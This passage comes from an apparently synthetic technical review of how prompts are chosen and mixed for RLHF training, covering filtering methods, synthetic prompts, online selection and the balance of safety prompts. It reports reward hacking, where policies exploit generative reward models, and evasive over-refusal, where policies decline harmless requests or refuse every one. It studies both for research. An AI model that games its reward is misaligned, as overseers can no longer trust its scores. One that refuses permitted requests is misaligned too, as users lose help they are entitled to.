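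For a pretrained model, most of the maths gain probably comes from a general improvement. Yin and colleagues raised the MATH500 score to 76.4 with only 1,000 chat prompts. They examined the errors and attributed the gain to better reasoning rather than better formatting, since badly formatted answers were rare even before training. A model may already be able to solve these problems, but unreliably, and almost any prompt that rewards careful answers could make it more consistent. Ivison's results also suggest this, since general prompts provided three-quarters of the gain on GSM8K.

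The chat scores are less certain than they look because a language model judged both conversation tests, and the policies wrote longer answers to AlpacaEval requests as their training prompts became more open-ended. Yin's group addressed these concerns by comparing the chat run with the verifier runs, which were similar to the reward-model run on maths prompts. The chat run still led after a correction for length and formatting, and it still led under a second judge, although the gap on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from about 31 points to 13. Chat prompts therefore seem to improve chat more than maths prompts do, but the size of the advantage depends on the judge.

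For a developer with a single reward model, mixed prompts look like a reasonable choice. Replacing half of the maths prompts with chat prompts did not measurably reduce maths performance, and it raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 20 points. Using only chat prompts gave even better results on conversation, so maths prompts are worth including mainly if a verifier can score the answers.

### Chatbot Arena data and safety

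These experiments provide little evidence about safety. Yin's group didn't measure it, and the benchmarks for *Rufus-Air* include no safety test, even though harmlessness was one of the aims of its RLHF stage. In Ivison's experiments, adding maths and coding prompts changed the safety score by less than a point on both starting models, as one would expect from prompts that seldom touch on anything harmful.

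Ivison et al. also found a much larger effect in another experiment, but there the reward model changed along with the prompts. They trained Tülu 2 13B on 20,465 comparisons from Chatbot Arena's 2023 data, in which visitors wrote the requests and voted on the answers. The safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. It stayed between 91.8 and 93.4 with the four other datasets in the comparison.

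Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers preferred more toxic answers. The prompts could also be a cause, since many visitors came to provoke the models. For PPO, the researchers used the Arena votes to train the reward model and the Arena prompts to train the policy, so both explanations fit the result. DPO learned from the Arena answers as well. It also ran with a weaker KL penalty (0.01 against 0.05), which may be one reason it did more damage.

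Their other DPO runs offer some help in separating the causes.

| Preference data | Who wrote the prompts | Who judged the answers | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 91.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Visitors | Visitors | 67.3 |
| ShareGPT part of UltraFeedback | Chatbot users | GPT-4 | 87.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | Crowd workers | 93.4 |

The ShareGPT part has 19,948 examples, about as many as the Arena set, and its prompts also come from real users. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the score fell by only 4 points. HH-RLHF contains many deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers, but its judges were asked to consider harm, and the score rose slightly. Both results suggest that the Arena votes lowered the score more than the Arena prompts did. The evidence is inconclusive, because ShareGPT users weren't trying to test the models the way Arena visitors were, and the answers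 also differed between datasets.

It is also unclear whether the lower safety score means more toxic text, fewer refusals of harmful requests, or more refusals of harmless ones.

Two more PPO runs would answer the question about prompts fairly directly. One would use the Arena prompts with the UltraFeedback reward model, and the other the UltraFeedback prompts with the Arena reward model. If safety fell only in the second run, developers could use Arena requests as RL prompts without much worry, as long as they didn't also use the visitors' votes to train the reward model.

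## Experiments that filter, rank or generate RLHF prompts

After deciding which subjects their RL prompts should cover, developers still have to choose prompts within each subject. Public sources contain millions, and a model can write more. To test a selection rule, an experimenter can keep the starting policy and reward the same, train on the prompts the rule selects, and ideally compare the result with training on a random sample of the same size.

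### Five million new prompts without a gain

The largest experiment of this kind comes from ByteDance. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used PPO to train two policies with about 25 and 150 billion parameters. They had one million prompts from public sources and human annotators, and collected another five million (six million according to one caption), mainly on maths, coding, instruction following and creative writing. The smaller policy scored 37.7 on the researchers' own test set after training on all the prompts, the same as with the original million. Its score peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then declined.

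To find out why, the group looked at the rewards. Verifiers, such as a sandbox that runs code, scored some tasks. For the others, a language model called a generative reward model scored the policy's answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a reference answer, with 0.5 for a tie. The reference for reasoning tasks was a known solution. For tasks such as creative writing, an ordinary reward model picked the reference from several answers by the SFT model.

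About 90% of the new prompts had scores above 0.5, which is hard to believe because a new answer from the SFT model would beat the best of five others only about one time in six, and could hardly be better than a correct solution. When Shen's group read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references. This reward hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

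### Keeping the prompts with the lowest scores

If high scores are a sign of reward hacking, a developer can use them to decide which prompts to leave out. The group's selection method, Pre-PPO, does this.

1. Have the policy answer each new prompt, and score the answer with the generative reward model.
2. Normalise the scores within each domain, such as maths or creative writing. Typical scores differ between domains, so without this step most of the selected prompts could come from the lowest-scoring domain.
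3. Keep the 10% of new prompts with the lowest normalised scores.
4. Add them to the original million and train again from the start.

To save compute, the group ran the selection with only the smaller policy and reused the result for the larger one. They also changed the order of training, starting with coding prompts alone, gradually adding maths, and ending with the full mixture. The table compares the two changes combined against training on the original million prompts.

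| Policy and test set | Original prompts | Selected prompts, coding and maths first |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, first test set | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| Larger, first test set | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| Smaller, harder test set | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| Larger, harder test set | 34.0 | 35.4 |

The gains of 1.1 to 1.4 points are small but consistent. The researchers used the first test set to pick each run's best checkpoint, so the harder set, which shares only some prompts with the first, is the better evidence. On the harder set, the larger policy improved most in science and maths, from 28.0 to 31.9, while its scores on knowledge and on understanding context hardly changed.

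Human raters also preferred the new version of the larger policy, and its overall rating rose from 64.4 to 67.6 (p = 0.01). Science and maths was the only category with a significant gain (p = 0.04). The one drawback the raters noticed was that the new policy's code had display problems more often.

Most of the benefit came from selecting the prompts. Without the new order, the larger policy still gained 1.1 of the 1.4 points on the harder set, scoring 35.1. The new order added the other 0.3 points overall, but about a point each in coding and in science and maths.

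Performance fell noticeably when the group kept the lowest 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of the lowest 10%, and they conclude that good prompts are scarce. The drop could also come from diluting the original million prompts, which make up about two-thirds of the set when 10% of the new prompts are kept but only 29% when 50% are. If the original prompts were better on average, adding more new ones would hurt performance however they were chosen. A run with a random 10% of the new prompts would have helped to settle this, but the group doesn't report one.

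Shen and colleagues describe the low-scoring prompts as harder for the policy and less open to reward hacking. Their follow-up analysis suggests that only the second property matters much. They sampled five answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed. Pre-PPO had dropped maths and logic prompts whose answers differed only in details, and creative writing and role-play prompts whose answers differed widely. When they put the discarded maths and logic prompts back, the overall score rose slightly. So the method probably works by removing writing and role-play prompts where the reward model is easy to exploit. A developer who has reliable rewards for a subject has little reason to discard that subject's high-scoring prompts.

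### Starting with coding and maths

The group chose its training order after comparing how long each type of reward kept improving test scores. Scores improved throughout the run on tasks with a verifier. They improved until about step 2,800 when the generative reward model had a known solution as its reference. They improved until about step 2,100 and then fell when its reference was an answer from the SFT model, or when the group used an ordinary reward model.

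These figures don't isolate the effect of the reward, because each type of reward scored different tasks, and creative writing may have less room for improvement than coding. But one would expect this ranking from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments with imperfect reward models. If a reward is useful for only about 2,000 steps, it makes sense to introduce its prompts late, so that the run ends before the policy learns to exploit it.

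On the smaller policy, starting with coding and maths raised the coding score above the baseline's plateau within 1,000 steps. The policy with selected prompts matched the baseline until about step 2,000, then kept improving up to step 4,000 while the baseline levelled off. A short trial run comparing the two sets of prompts would therefore have shown no difference.

The *Rufus-Air* team trained with verifiers before RLHF and the *Nemotron-Cascade* team did so after it, and both reported gains. Changing the order made a difference of only 0.3 points overall in ByteDance's experiment, so it probably matters less than avoiding prompts with unreliable rewards.

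### Filtering prompts by their worst answers

Pre-PPO keeps prompts on which the policy does badly. Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), a method from Meta, appears to do the opposite. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) assume in *R.I.P.* that low-quality prompts lead to answers that are poor and vary widely in quality. This is plausible for raw chat logs. If a user writes "make it shorter" and forgets to paste the text, one answer may ask for the text and another may invent it.

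The filter uses preference pairs. A model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become the preferred and rejected answers. Yu and colleagues drop prompts where the rejected answer has a low score or the gap between the two scores is wide. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, *R.I.P.* reports improvements of 9.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.7% on Arena-Hard over unfiltered prompts.

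The findings of RIP and Pre-PPO can both be correct because the methods use different scores. Pre-PPO compares the policy's answer with another answer to the same prompt. A garbled prompt is likely to spoil both answers, so a low score suggests the policy could have done better. RIP relies partly on the reward model's raw score, which may be low because the prompt is bad or because it is difficult, so RIP probably also discards some good but difficult prompts.

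Another weakness of filtering by raw score is that a reward model's scores for different prompts may not be comparable. RIP's success suggests that the scores still contain some information about prompts. But another team at Meta found that using a single threshold for all prompts changed the mix of topics, because some categories had higher scores than others. They modified the filter to compare only prompts generated from the same examples.

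### Generating new prompts from human ones

That team's paper uses filtering to improve synthetic prompts. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, generate prompts for open-ended requests in four steps.

1. Start with 4,000 WildChat prompts that RIP had selected from 20,000, and sort them into eight categories, such as writing or programming.
2. Show a model two prompts from the same category. The model lists what they have in common, plans a similar prompt and writes it.
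3. Generate 32 new prompts from each pair of examples. Have a model answer each one several times, and score the answers with a reward model.
4. Give each new prompt the score of its worst answer, and keep the prompt with the highest score out of the 32.

With 5,000 pairs of examples, this produces 160,000 candidates and keeps 5,000 of them. The team then used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 5,000 preference pairs from each source of prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote 64 answers and a reward model, adjusted to favour shorter answers, picked the pair. The scores are averages over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with two judge models for each. Before training, the average was 27.1.

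| Source of the prompts | Unfiltered | Filtered with RIP |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (human) | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct (synthetic, no planning) | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct (synthetic, with planning) | 53.9 | 54.7 |

One sentence in the paper swaps the two WildChat labels, but the results table and another sentence both give 50.7 as the filtered score.

The synthetic prompts led by 7.1 points without filtering and by 4.0 with it. The larger figure overstates their advantage, since even the "unfiltered" synthetic prompts came from human prompts that had already passed the filter. Comparing these unfiltered synthetic prompts with the filtered WildChat prompts is fairer, and reduces the lead to 3.2 points. Longer answers probably don't explain the lead, because between the two filtered sets it was larger on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length (about 5 points), than on Arena-Hard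 (1 to 4 points).

Filtering helped the human prompts most, adding 3.9 points for WildChat but only 0.8 for the planned synthetic prompts. Filtering the synthetic prompts also meant generating 32 candidates for each prompt and answering all of them. Filtering is evidently worthwhile for raw chat logs, but it may not be worth the extra compute for carefully generated prompts.

The team also tried online DPO, in which the model generates new answers during training and the reward model sorts them into pairs. Filtered synthetic prompts scored 67.1 and WildChat prompts scored 63.1. Some of this gap may be due to filtering, because the table doesn't label these WildChat prompts as filtered. If they were unfiltered, and filtering helped as much as it did in ordinary DPO, it would account for nearly the whole gap.

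The advantage also depends on the instructions given to the generating model. Prompts generated with Self-Instruct but no planning were about as good as raw WildChat prompts, and a version with only brief reasoning scored 46.6. The results therefore don't show that synthetic prompts are better in general. They also don't contradict the SFT experiments in which human instructions beat Magpie's, because Magpie's generator works without any human examples, while every synthetic prompt here was generated from two real requests.

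#### Generated problems with checkable answers

For tasks with a verifier, a generated problem also needs a correct answer. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues have the model write a problem and solve it in the same response. The model then attempts the problem several more times without seeing that solution, and the problem is kept only if the most common answer matches the original one. This removes problems with wrong answers and problems that are too difficult for the model.

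In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with GRPO and tested on three maths benchmarks and one of advanced science questions. Training on 893 problems from s1k, a set of challenging reasoning questions, raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.6. The average reached 50.9 with 893 synthetic problems modelled on the s1k questions, and 54.2 with 893 filtered synthetic problems. With 10,000 filtered synthetic problems it reached 58.7, compared with 47.5 for 10,000 problems from a public collection.

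Performance depended heavily on a correct answer key. In a variant where the generating model wrote only the question, the trained model scored 51.4 when the answers came from Qwen3-4B, a finished reasoning model, and 41.9 when they came from the base model. A verifier with a wrong key rewards mistakes and penalises correct work. However, wrong keys can't explain why s1k did worse, because its answers came from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Its questions may have been too hard for a 4-billion-parameter model to learn much from.

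### Whether hard prompts are better

Shen's group recommends prompts with low scores, while the s1k result suggests that prompts can be too hard. Earlier results also conflict. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues note in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* that some studies favour pairs with a large reward gap, which they call easier, and others favour pairs with a small one. The disagreement comes partly from how "hard" is defined and partly from the training method.

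Gou and Nguyen (2024), in *Mixed Preference Optimization*, sampled two answers from an SFT version of Llama 2 7B for each of about 80,000 prompts in HH-RLHF. They called a prompt easy if a reward model gave the two answers clearly different scores, and hard otherwise. This gave 20,000 easy prompts and 60,000 hard ones. A simple request can therefore count as hard if the model answers it equally well both times.

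DPO reached a slightly higher reward with the easy prompts alone (1.907) than with the full set (1.859), although the easy prompts made up only a quarter of the data. It did worse with the hard prompts than with the easy ones. PPO did best with the full set.

Pairs of answers with similar scores are more of a problem for DPO than for PPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge prefers the better answer 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, but only 55% of the time when they differ by 0.2. The label on a close pair is therefore little better than a coin flip, yet DPO still trains on it. PPO scores new answers as the policy changes, so it matters little that two early answers were equally good.

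These rewards come from the same reward model that trained the PPO policy, so they are a poor basis for comparing PPO with DPO. They also can't be used to detect reward hacking. The comparisons within each method are more trustworthy, though they come from one small model and one dataset.

Gou and Nguyen also combined the two methods, training with DPO on the easy prompts and then PPO on the hard ones. The combined model reached a reward of 2.80, compared with 2.51 for a model trained with PPO on all the prompts. In a blind comparison on 50 requests for help, human experts preferred the combined model 62% of the time and the PPO model 19%. On 50 prompts about harmlessness, 78% of the comparisons were ties.

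However, this isn't good evidence for dividing prompts by difficulty, because the KL penalty also changed. In the second stage, it was based on distance from the DPO model instead of the SFT model, so the policy could move further from where it began for the same penalty. When the researchers switched the penalty back to the SFT model, the reward fell to 1.92, well below plain PPO's.

#### Preference pairs that are too hard for DPO

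Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define difficulty by how well a trained model handles an example it hasn't seen. They split a preference dataset in half at random, train a model with DPO on each half, and record its loss on the other half. After three splits, they sort the examples by average loss. A high loss means the models put the two answers in the wrong order, or in the right order by only a small margin. Models of 2 to 9 billion parameters learned the examples in much the same order, so the difficulty doesn't seem to be specific to one run.

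Training on the difficult UltraFeedback examples lowered the win rate by 9.4% across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Dropping these examples mattered more than presenting the rest in order of difficulty. Keeping only the easier half raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9% to 16% over ordinary DPO. The researchers chose to keep half based on an experiment that used the AlpacaEval prompts but a different judge, so these gains are probably a little optimistic.

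They attribute the harm to the model's limited capacity. A test with three sizes of Qwen 2.5 supports this view, as the share of the data that worked best rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. They also argue that label errors aren't the main cause, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of examples didn't help.

That test doesn't rule out noisy labels, because reversing labels helps only if most of them are wrong. If 45% of the labels on close pairs are wrong, reversing them makes 55% wrong. Noisy judgements could therefore explain much of the damage without any limit on capacity, as they seem to in Gou and Nguyen's experiment. A developer using DPO can drop such pairs whichever explanation is right, but one using PPO shouldn't drop a prompt just because two old answers to it were hard to rank.

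### Choosing prompts during training

A prompt's difficulty also changes as the policy improves, so a fixed selection gradually goes out of date. Online selection instead chooses new prompts for every batch. It is most common with GRPO and verifiers, where a prompt gives no signal if all its answers are right or all are wrong. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate of $q$, the reward's variance is $q(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 0.5$, so most methods look for prompts that the policy solves about half the time.

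In dynamic sampling, the policy answers more prompts than training needs, and the algorithm discards those whose answers all earn the same reward. This works well but wastes many answers. To avoid this, *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) introduced Model Predictive Prompt Selection (MoPPS), which predicts each prompt's success rate from past results.

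MoPPS maintains a probability distribution over each prompt's success rate, called a Beta distribution, and updates it whenever the policy answers the prompt. In its simplest form, this amounts to counting. If each prompt starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and the policy then solves it in six of eight attempts, the predicted rate is

$$\frac{1+6}{2+8}=70\%.$$

The calculation takes almost no compute, but Qu and colleagues (2026) point out two drawbacks. The prediction becomes outdated if the policy improves on a prompt through training on others, and a prompt that the policy has never answered has no history.

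Their successor to MoPPS, Generalizable Predictive Prompt Selection (GPS), uses a small neural network to share information between prompts. The network predicts the policy's current success rate on a prompt from a numerical representation of its text and the recent results on all prompts. To build a batch, GPS adds one prompt at a time, favouring those with a predicted rate near 50% and those that differ from the rest of the batch and from the previous batch. After the policy answers the batch, both the policy and the network learn from the results.

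Qu and colleagues compared several methods on about 40,000 competition maths problems. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks and total training time for two reasoning models. GRESO, another predictive method, uses past rewards to predict which prompts will give no signal, and skips them.

| Selection method | 1.5B model | Hours | 7B model | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.9 | 16 | 65.5 | 40 |
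| MoPPS | 55.4 | 17 | 65.9 | 42 |
| GRESO | 55.2 | 27 | 65.8 | 53 |
| Dynamic sampling | 56.5 | 30 | 67.0 | 77 |
| GPS | 56.5 | 16 | 67.4 | 49 |

GPS did about as well as dynamic sampling in far less time, and it reached the accuracy of random selection in fewer steps. But its final gain over random selection was under 2 points. MoPPS gained only about half a point and scored about a point below dynamic sampling on both models, although the MoPPS paper reports that it matches or outperforms such methods. On arithmetic puzzles, GPS had a larger advantage over random selection, 4 to 6 points.

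#### How much the choice of maths prompts matters

A method from October 2026 tries to choose the prompts before training without any rewards. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, have the model begin an answer $y$ to each question $x$, then measure how much more probable the first $K$ tokens are with the question than without it:

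$$\sum_{t=1}^{K}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

They keep the questions with the highest totals, which they expect to shape the model's reasoning most. In six comparisons with random subsets of the same size, the selected questions did worse once and better five times, by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Repeated runs of a single setting varied by about as much.

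The result for random subsets is more striking. Training on seven random problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 19.9 to 36.7, about 86% of the gain from training on all 350, which raised it to 39.4. This agrees with the maths gains that Yin and colleagues got from only 1,000 chat prompts. If almost any set of prompts works, selection rules can add little. Selection may matter more for larger models, or for those that have already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

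#### Applying online selection to reward models

Most of this evidence comes from maths and logic tasks with verifiers. The MoPPS paper says that its method assumes roughly binary rewards, but an ordinary reward model's scores have no clear line between success and failure. A developer using such a model could choose prompts by the spread of their scores. This is better than using the average score in one respect, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the spread.

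*RAGEN-2* (2026) describes a way to filter prompts when training agents, which are models that act over several steps. At each training step, the policy attempts every candidate prompt several times, and the algorithm ranks the prompts by the variance of their rewards. It then keeps just enough of the highest-ranked prompts to account for a set share of the total variance. This is meant to prevent the policy from settling into reasoning that ignores the input, which can happen when rewards hardly vary and terms such as the KL penalty dominate the update.

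Ranking prompts by the variance of their scores could backfire with a learned reward model. That variance is the variance of the true quality plus that of the reward model's errors. If true quality varied equally on every prompt, the ranking would pick the prompts on which the reward model is least reliable. RIP drops prompts with a wide gap between the best and worst answers for a related reason. A wide spread may be a good sign when a program checks the answers, but a warning sign when a reward model scores answers to vague requests from a chat log.

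Online selection could also weaken safety, though none of these experiments tests for that. When a policy reliably refuses a harmful request, its answers usually earn similar rewards, so the algorithm will tend to leave that request out. This does little harm at first, but if training on other prompts later weakens the refusals, training has to include harmful requests again to correct the problem. A method that relies on each prompt's old results might not detect the change. Developers could guard against this by reserving a minimum share of every batch for harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, whatever the predicted success rates.

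## Experiments that balance helpfulness and harmlessness prompts in RLHF

A developer who reserves part of every training batch for harmful requests must decide how large that part should be. The policy may help plan a burglary if there are too few such requests, and may decline anything that sounds unpleasant if there are too many. The effect of the proportion also depends on which answers the judges preferred in the reward model's data and on the rule that turns scores into a reward, so training on the same harmful request can lead a policy either to refuse or to comply. Most studies of this question changed at least two of these three factors at once.

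### Two sets of conversations with opposite instructions

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Several later experiments used the project's public dataset, HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers talked with a 52-billion-parameter model and saw two answers at every turn. For the helpfulness set, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke the model and chose the *more harmful* answer, which the reward model learned to score lower.

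Each conversation continued from the answer the worker chose, so helpfulness conversations tended to get better and red-team conversations tended to get worse. The workers also used better models as the project went on.

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several answers, as picked by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
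| RLHF policies, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

Red-team comparisons make up 27% of the total, but nearly all of them involve answers from the weakest model. The reward model therefore learned very little about how a well-trained policy might respond to a harmful request.

For their main RLHF runs, Bai's team combined 137,000 prompts from the first two rows with 369,000 that a language model had generated using about ten good human prompts as examples, so 73% of the RL prompts were synthetic. They report that the policy learned about as efficiently from generated prompts as from human ones, and that they used both for variety. This is encouraging for developers with few human prompts, but the generated prompts imitated human ones from the same project, so the result doesn't show that a model could have replaced the crowdworkers from the start.

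### How harmlessness training made the policies evasive

Many of the early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai, Jones and colleagues think training had optimised the policies too far for harmlessness and not far enough for helpfulness. A reply such as "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a red-team prompt, and learning to detect harmful requests and give that reply is much easier than learning to be helpful. When the team tracked the two scores separately on held-out prompts, the policy's harmlessness score had reached the extreme upper end of the range in the reward model's data, where reward models are least reliable. Its helpfulness score was still within the normal range. The KL penalty did little to constrain the policy because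 its coefficient was only 0.001.

The labels also contributed, because workers picked the more harmful answer at each turn. The later turns of their conversations therefore rarely contained a good response to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the user out of it. The reward model learned from this data what to penalize, and a model trained against it could avoid all of those penalties by flatly refusing.

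Bai's team partly solved the problem of evasiveness by using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts in RLHF. They don't report the old or new fraction, so this is only weak evidence about the best proportion. The improvement suggests that the evasiveness came from limited training and spillover between prompts, because changing the proportion would not affect an ideal policy.

### Why no single proportion is right

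A simplified calculation shows how the prompts interact with the reward. Suppose that a policy can't tell certain harmful requests from their harmless look-alikes, so it refuses both with the same probability $\rho$. Let $p$ be the harmful share of these RL prompts. On a harmful one, refusing earns $a$ more reward than answering, and on a harmless one it earns $b$ less. The average reward then changes with the refusal probability at the rate

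$$\frac{dJ}{d\rho}=p\,a-(1-p)\,b,$$

so training pushes the policy towards refusal whenever $p$ is above $b/(a+b)$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 2, the threshold is 50%. If the reward model barely objects to refusals of harmless requests, so that $b$ is only 0.2, the threshold falls to 9%.

The developer sets $p$ by choosing prompts, while $a$ and $b$ depend on the preference labels and the reward rule. A real policy can partly distinguish the two kinds of request, which weakens the effect. The calculation also suggests that adding coding questions would do little to reduce over-refusal, since they don't resemble harmful requests and leave $p$ unchanged. The work on refusal triggers in fine-tuning suggests the same.

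Bai, Jones and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on proportions, but they varied the reward model's data, not the RL prompts. They kept the total at 42,000 comparisons and raised the harmlessness share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance at ranking answers of the other kind. In the calculation, a reward model trained only on helpfulness makes $a$ negative, because it gives a higher score to the answer that helps the bank robber.

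Larger reward models were less sensitive to the mix. When the team raised the weight of the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. A developer with a large reward model can probably use quite uneven preference data, as long as it includes both kinds. However, this experiment measured how well the reward models ranked existing answers, which in other experiments has been a poor predictor of how well the trained policy performs.

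### Human and generated prompts in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, published later in 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues tried to remove the evasiveness by replacing human harmlessness labels with labels from a model guided by 16 short written principles. They kept human labels for helpfulness.

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a red-team prompt. It then criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, and repeats this to give four revisions.
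2. A pretrained model goes through SFT on the revisions, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests, two for each.
3. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each red-team prompt. A feedback model reads both with one of the principles and estimates the probability that each is the less harmful.
4. These probabilities and the human helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, which then scores the policy's answers in reinforcement learning.

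Both training stages combined human-written and generated prompts.

| Prompts | Supervised stage | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team, human-written | 42,496 | 42,496 |
| Red-team, generated | 140,335 | 631,477 |
| Helpfulness, human-written | 135,296 | 135,296 |
| Helpfulness, generated | 0 | 474,300 |

Humans wrote 56% of the prompts in the supervised stage but only 14% of those in reinforcement learning. Red-team prompts made up 57% of the prompts in the supervised stage and 53% in reinforcement learning. They accounted for 73% of the SFT examples because each red-team prompt produced twice as many responses as each helpfulness prompt. This mix worked, but the team never varied the proportions, so it may not be the best one.

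#### The same prompts with different labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues report that the resulting policy was almost never evasive. It usually engaged with harmful requests and explained its objections. At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers judged it less harmful than policies trained on human harmlessness labels.

All the reinforcement learning runs in the paper used the same prompts, more than half of which were red-team prompts. The comparison policy, trained with human labels, was often evasive, while the new policy was less so. This suggests that a large share of harmful requests doesn't make a policy evasive by itself. The labels are the most likely cause of the difference, but the starting models also differed. The new policy started from a model that had gone through SFT on revised answers, which were rarely evasive, while the comparison policy started from a pretrained model.

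A third run used a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Its policy became more harmful during training, as measured by an automatic harmfulness score, even though it was trained on the same red-team prompts as the others. A developer who adds harmful requests to the RL prompts without a reward model that penalizes harm may be training the policy to comply with them.

The evidence about evasiveness is less solid than the counts. It rests on the team's reading of sample answers, and they don't report how often each policy refused harmless requests. The instructions to the human judges also favoured the new method. When two answers were equally harmless, the judges had to prefer one that explained the harm over an evasive one. Most of the human labels used for the older policy came from workers who had no such instruction, and those labels had discouraged such explanations.

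Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) compares the safety of models by having people judge their answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. It warns that the content standards the judges applied were probably biased towards Meta's own models. Safety ratings of this kind partly measure how closely a model's training followed those standards.

With too much training, the Constitutional AI policy became overly harsh with some users and ended most replies to red-team prompts with stock reassurances that the user was valued and cared for. Two changes seemed to help, neither of which altered the prompts. One was rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers. The other was using the feedback model's probabilities as labels instead of a firm choice between the two answers, which presumably kept the reward model from becoming overconfident.

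### Sorting prompts by the kind of answer wanted

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI sorted about 6,700 safety-related conversations by the answer they wanted from the model, rather than into the coarser categories of "harmful" and "harmless".

A request for criminal advice calls for a "hard refusal", a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A request for methods of self-harm calls for a "soft refusal", which acknowledges the user's emotional state before declining. The remaining prompts call for a normal answer, though some are close to the kind the model should refuse, such as a request to classify hateful text rather than write it. The main runs used equal numbers of hard-refusal and normal-answer prompts, and about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts.

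Instead of having people compare answers, Mu's team turned their policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it contains an apology or judges the user. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. To find the weights $w_i$, the team generated four answers of known quality for each prompt. For a hard-refusal prompt, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with the forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights until better answers beat worse ones by at least one point wherever possible. With about 20 weights for each type of answer, this takes a few minutes on a laptop.

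They compared the result with a policy trained only for helpfulness and with one trained on human safety labels. Annotators who had worked on similar prompts for months provided those labels by rating four answers to each safety prompt on a scale of 1 to 7. Higher scores are better in every column of the table. People judged the first two columns, and other models judged the last two.

| Policy | Harmless requests answered | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Safe answers to harmful WildChat requests |
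|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 98.1% | 93.6% | 100% | 85.7% |
| Human safety labels | 84.7% | 100% | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.0% | 97.3% | 99.5% | 95.2% |

The last two policies used the same safety prompts, so the prompts can't explain why one refused five times as many harmless requests in the human evaluation. Their SFT data also differed, with one policy trained on ideal answers written by people and the other on generated answers.

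It seems that a policy can score well on XSTest and still often refuse harmless requests from real users. The harmless requests in the human evaluation came from XSTest and from WildChat conversations that a moderation model had flagged. If people and GPT-4 judged the XSTest answers alike, the policy with human labels must have refused roughly 40% of the harmless WildChat requests to reach the overall figure. This is my rough estimate from a small sample.

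#### A gap in the preference labels

After the first PPO run with the human labels, the policy refused every harmless request in the team's evaluation and scored perfectly on safety. Mu and colleagues traced this to the reward model's data, which had too few low-ranked refusals of harmless requests. If annotators compare only helpful answers to a harmless question, the reward model never learns that refusing it is bad. In the calculation above, $b$ is then close to zero, and even a small share of harmful look-alikes pushes the policy towards refusal.

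The team repaired the data before the run in the table, but may not have fixed it completely. The comparison is therefore better evidence about this gap than about human labels in general. It also shows that a small amount of data can have a large effect, since the human safety labels were only about 1% of the reward model's data.

A developer whose policy refuses too many harmless requests should check how the reward model scores those refusals before changing the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The check requires a few hundred prompts and no training. If refusals score nearly as well as good answers, adding harmless prompts will help only a little.

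Mu's team summarise each policy with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the first two columns. The score is 97.1 for rule-based rewards, 95.8 for helpfulness only and 91.7 for human labels. The helpfulness-only policy, which had no safety training, scores higher than the human-label policy, which produced no unsafe content, because F1 gives an unsafe answer the same weight as an unnecessary refusal. Few developers would weight the two equally when the harm is serious, so the separate rates are more useful than the combined score.

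### Changing only the safety prompts

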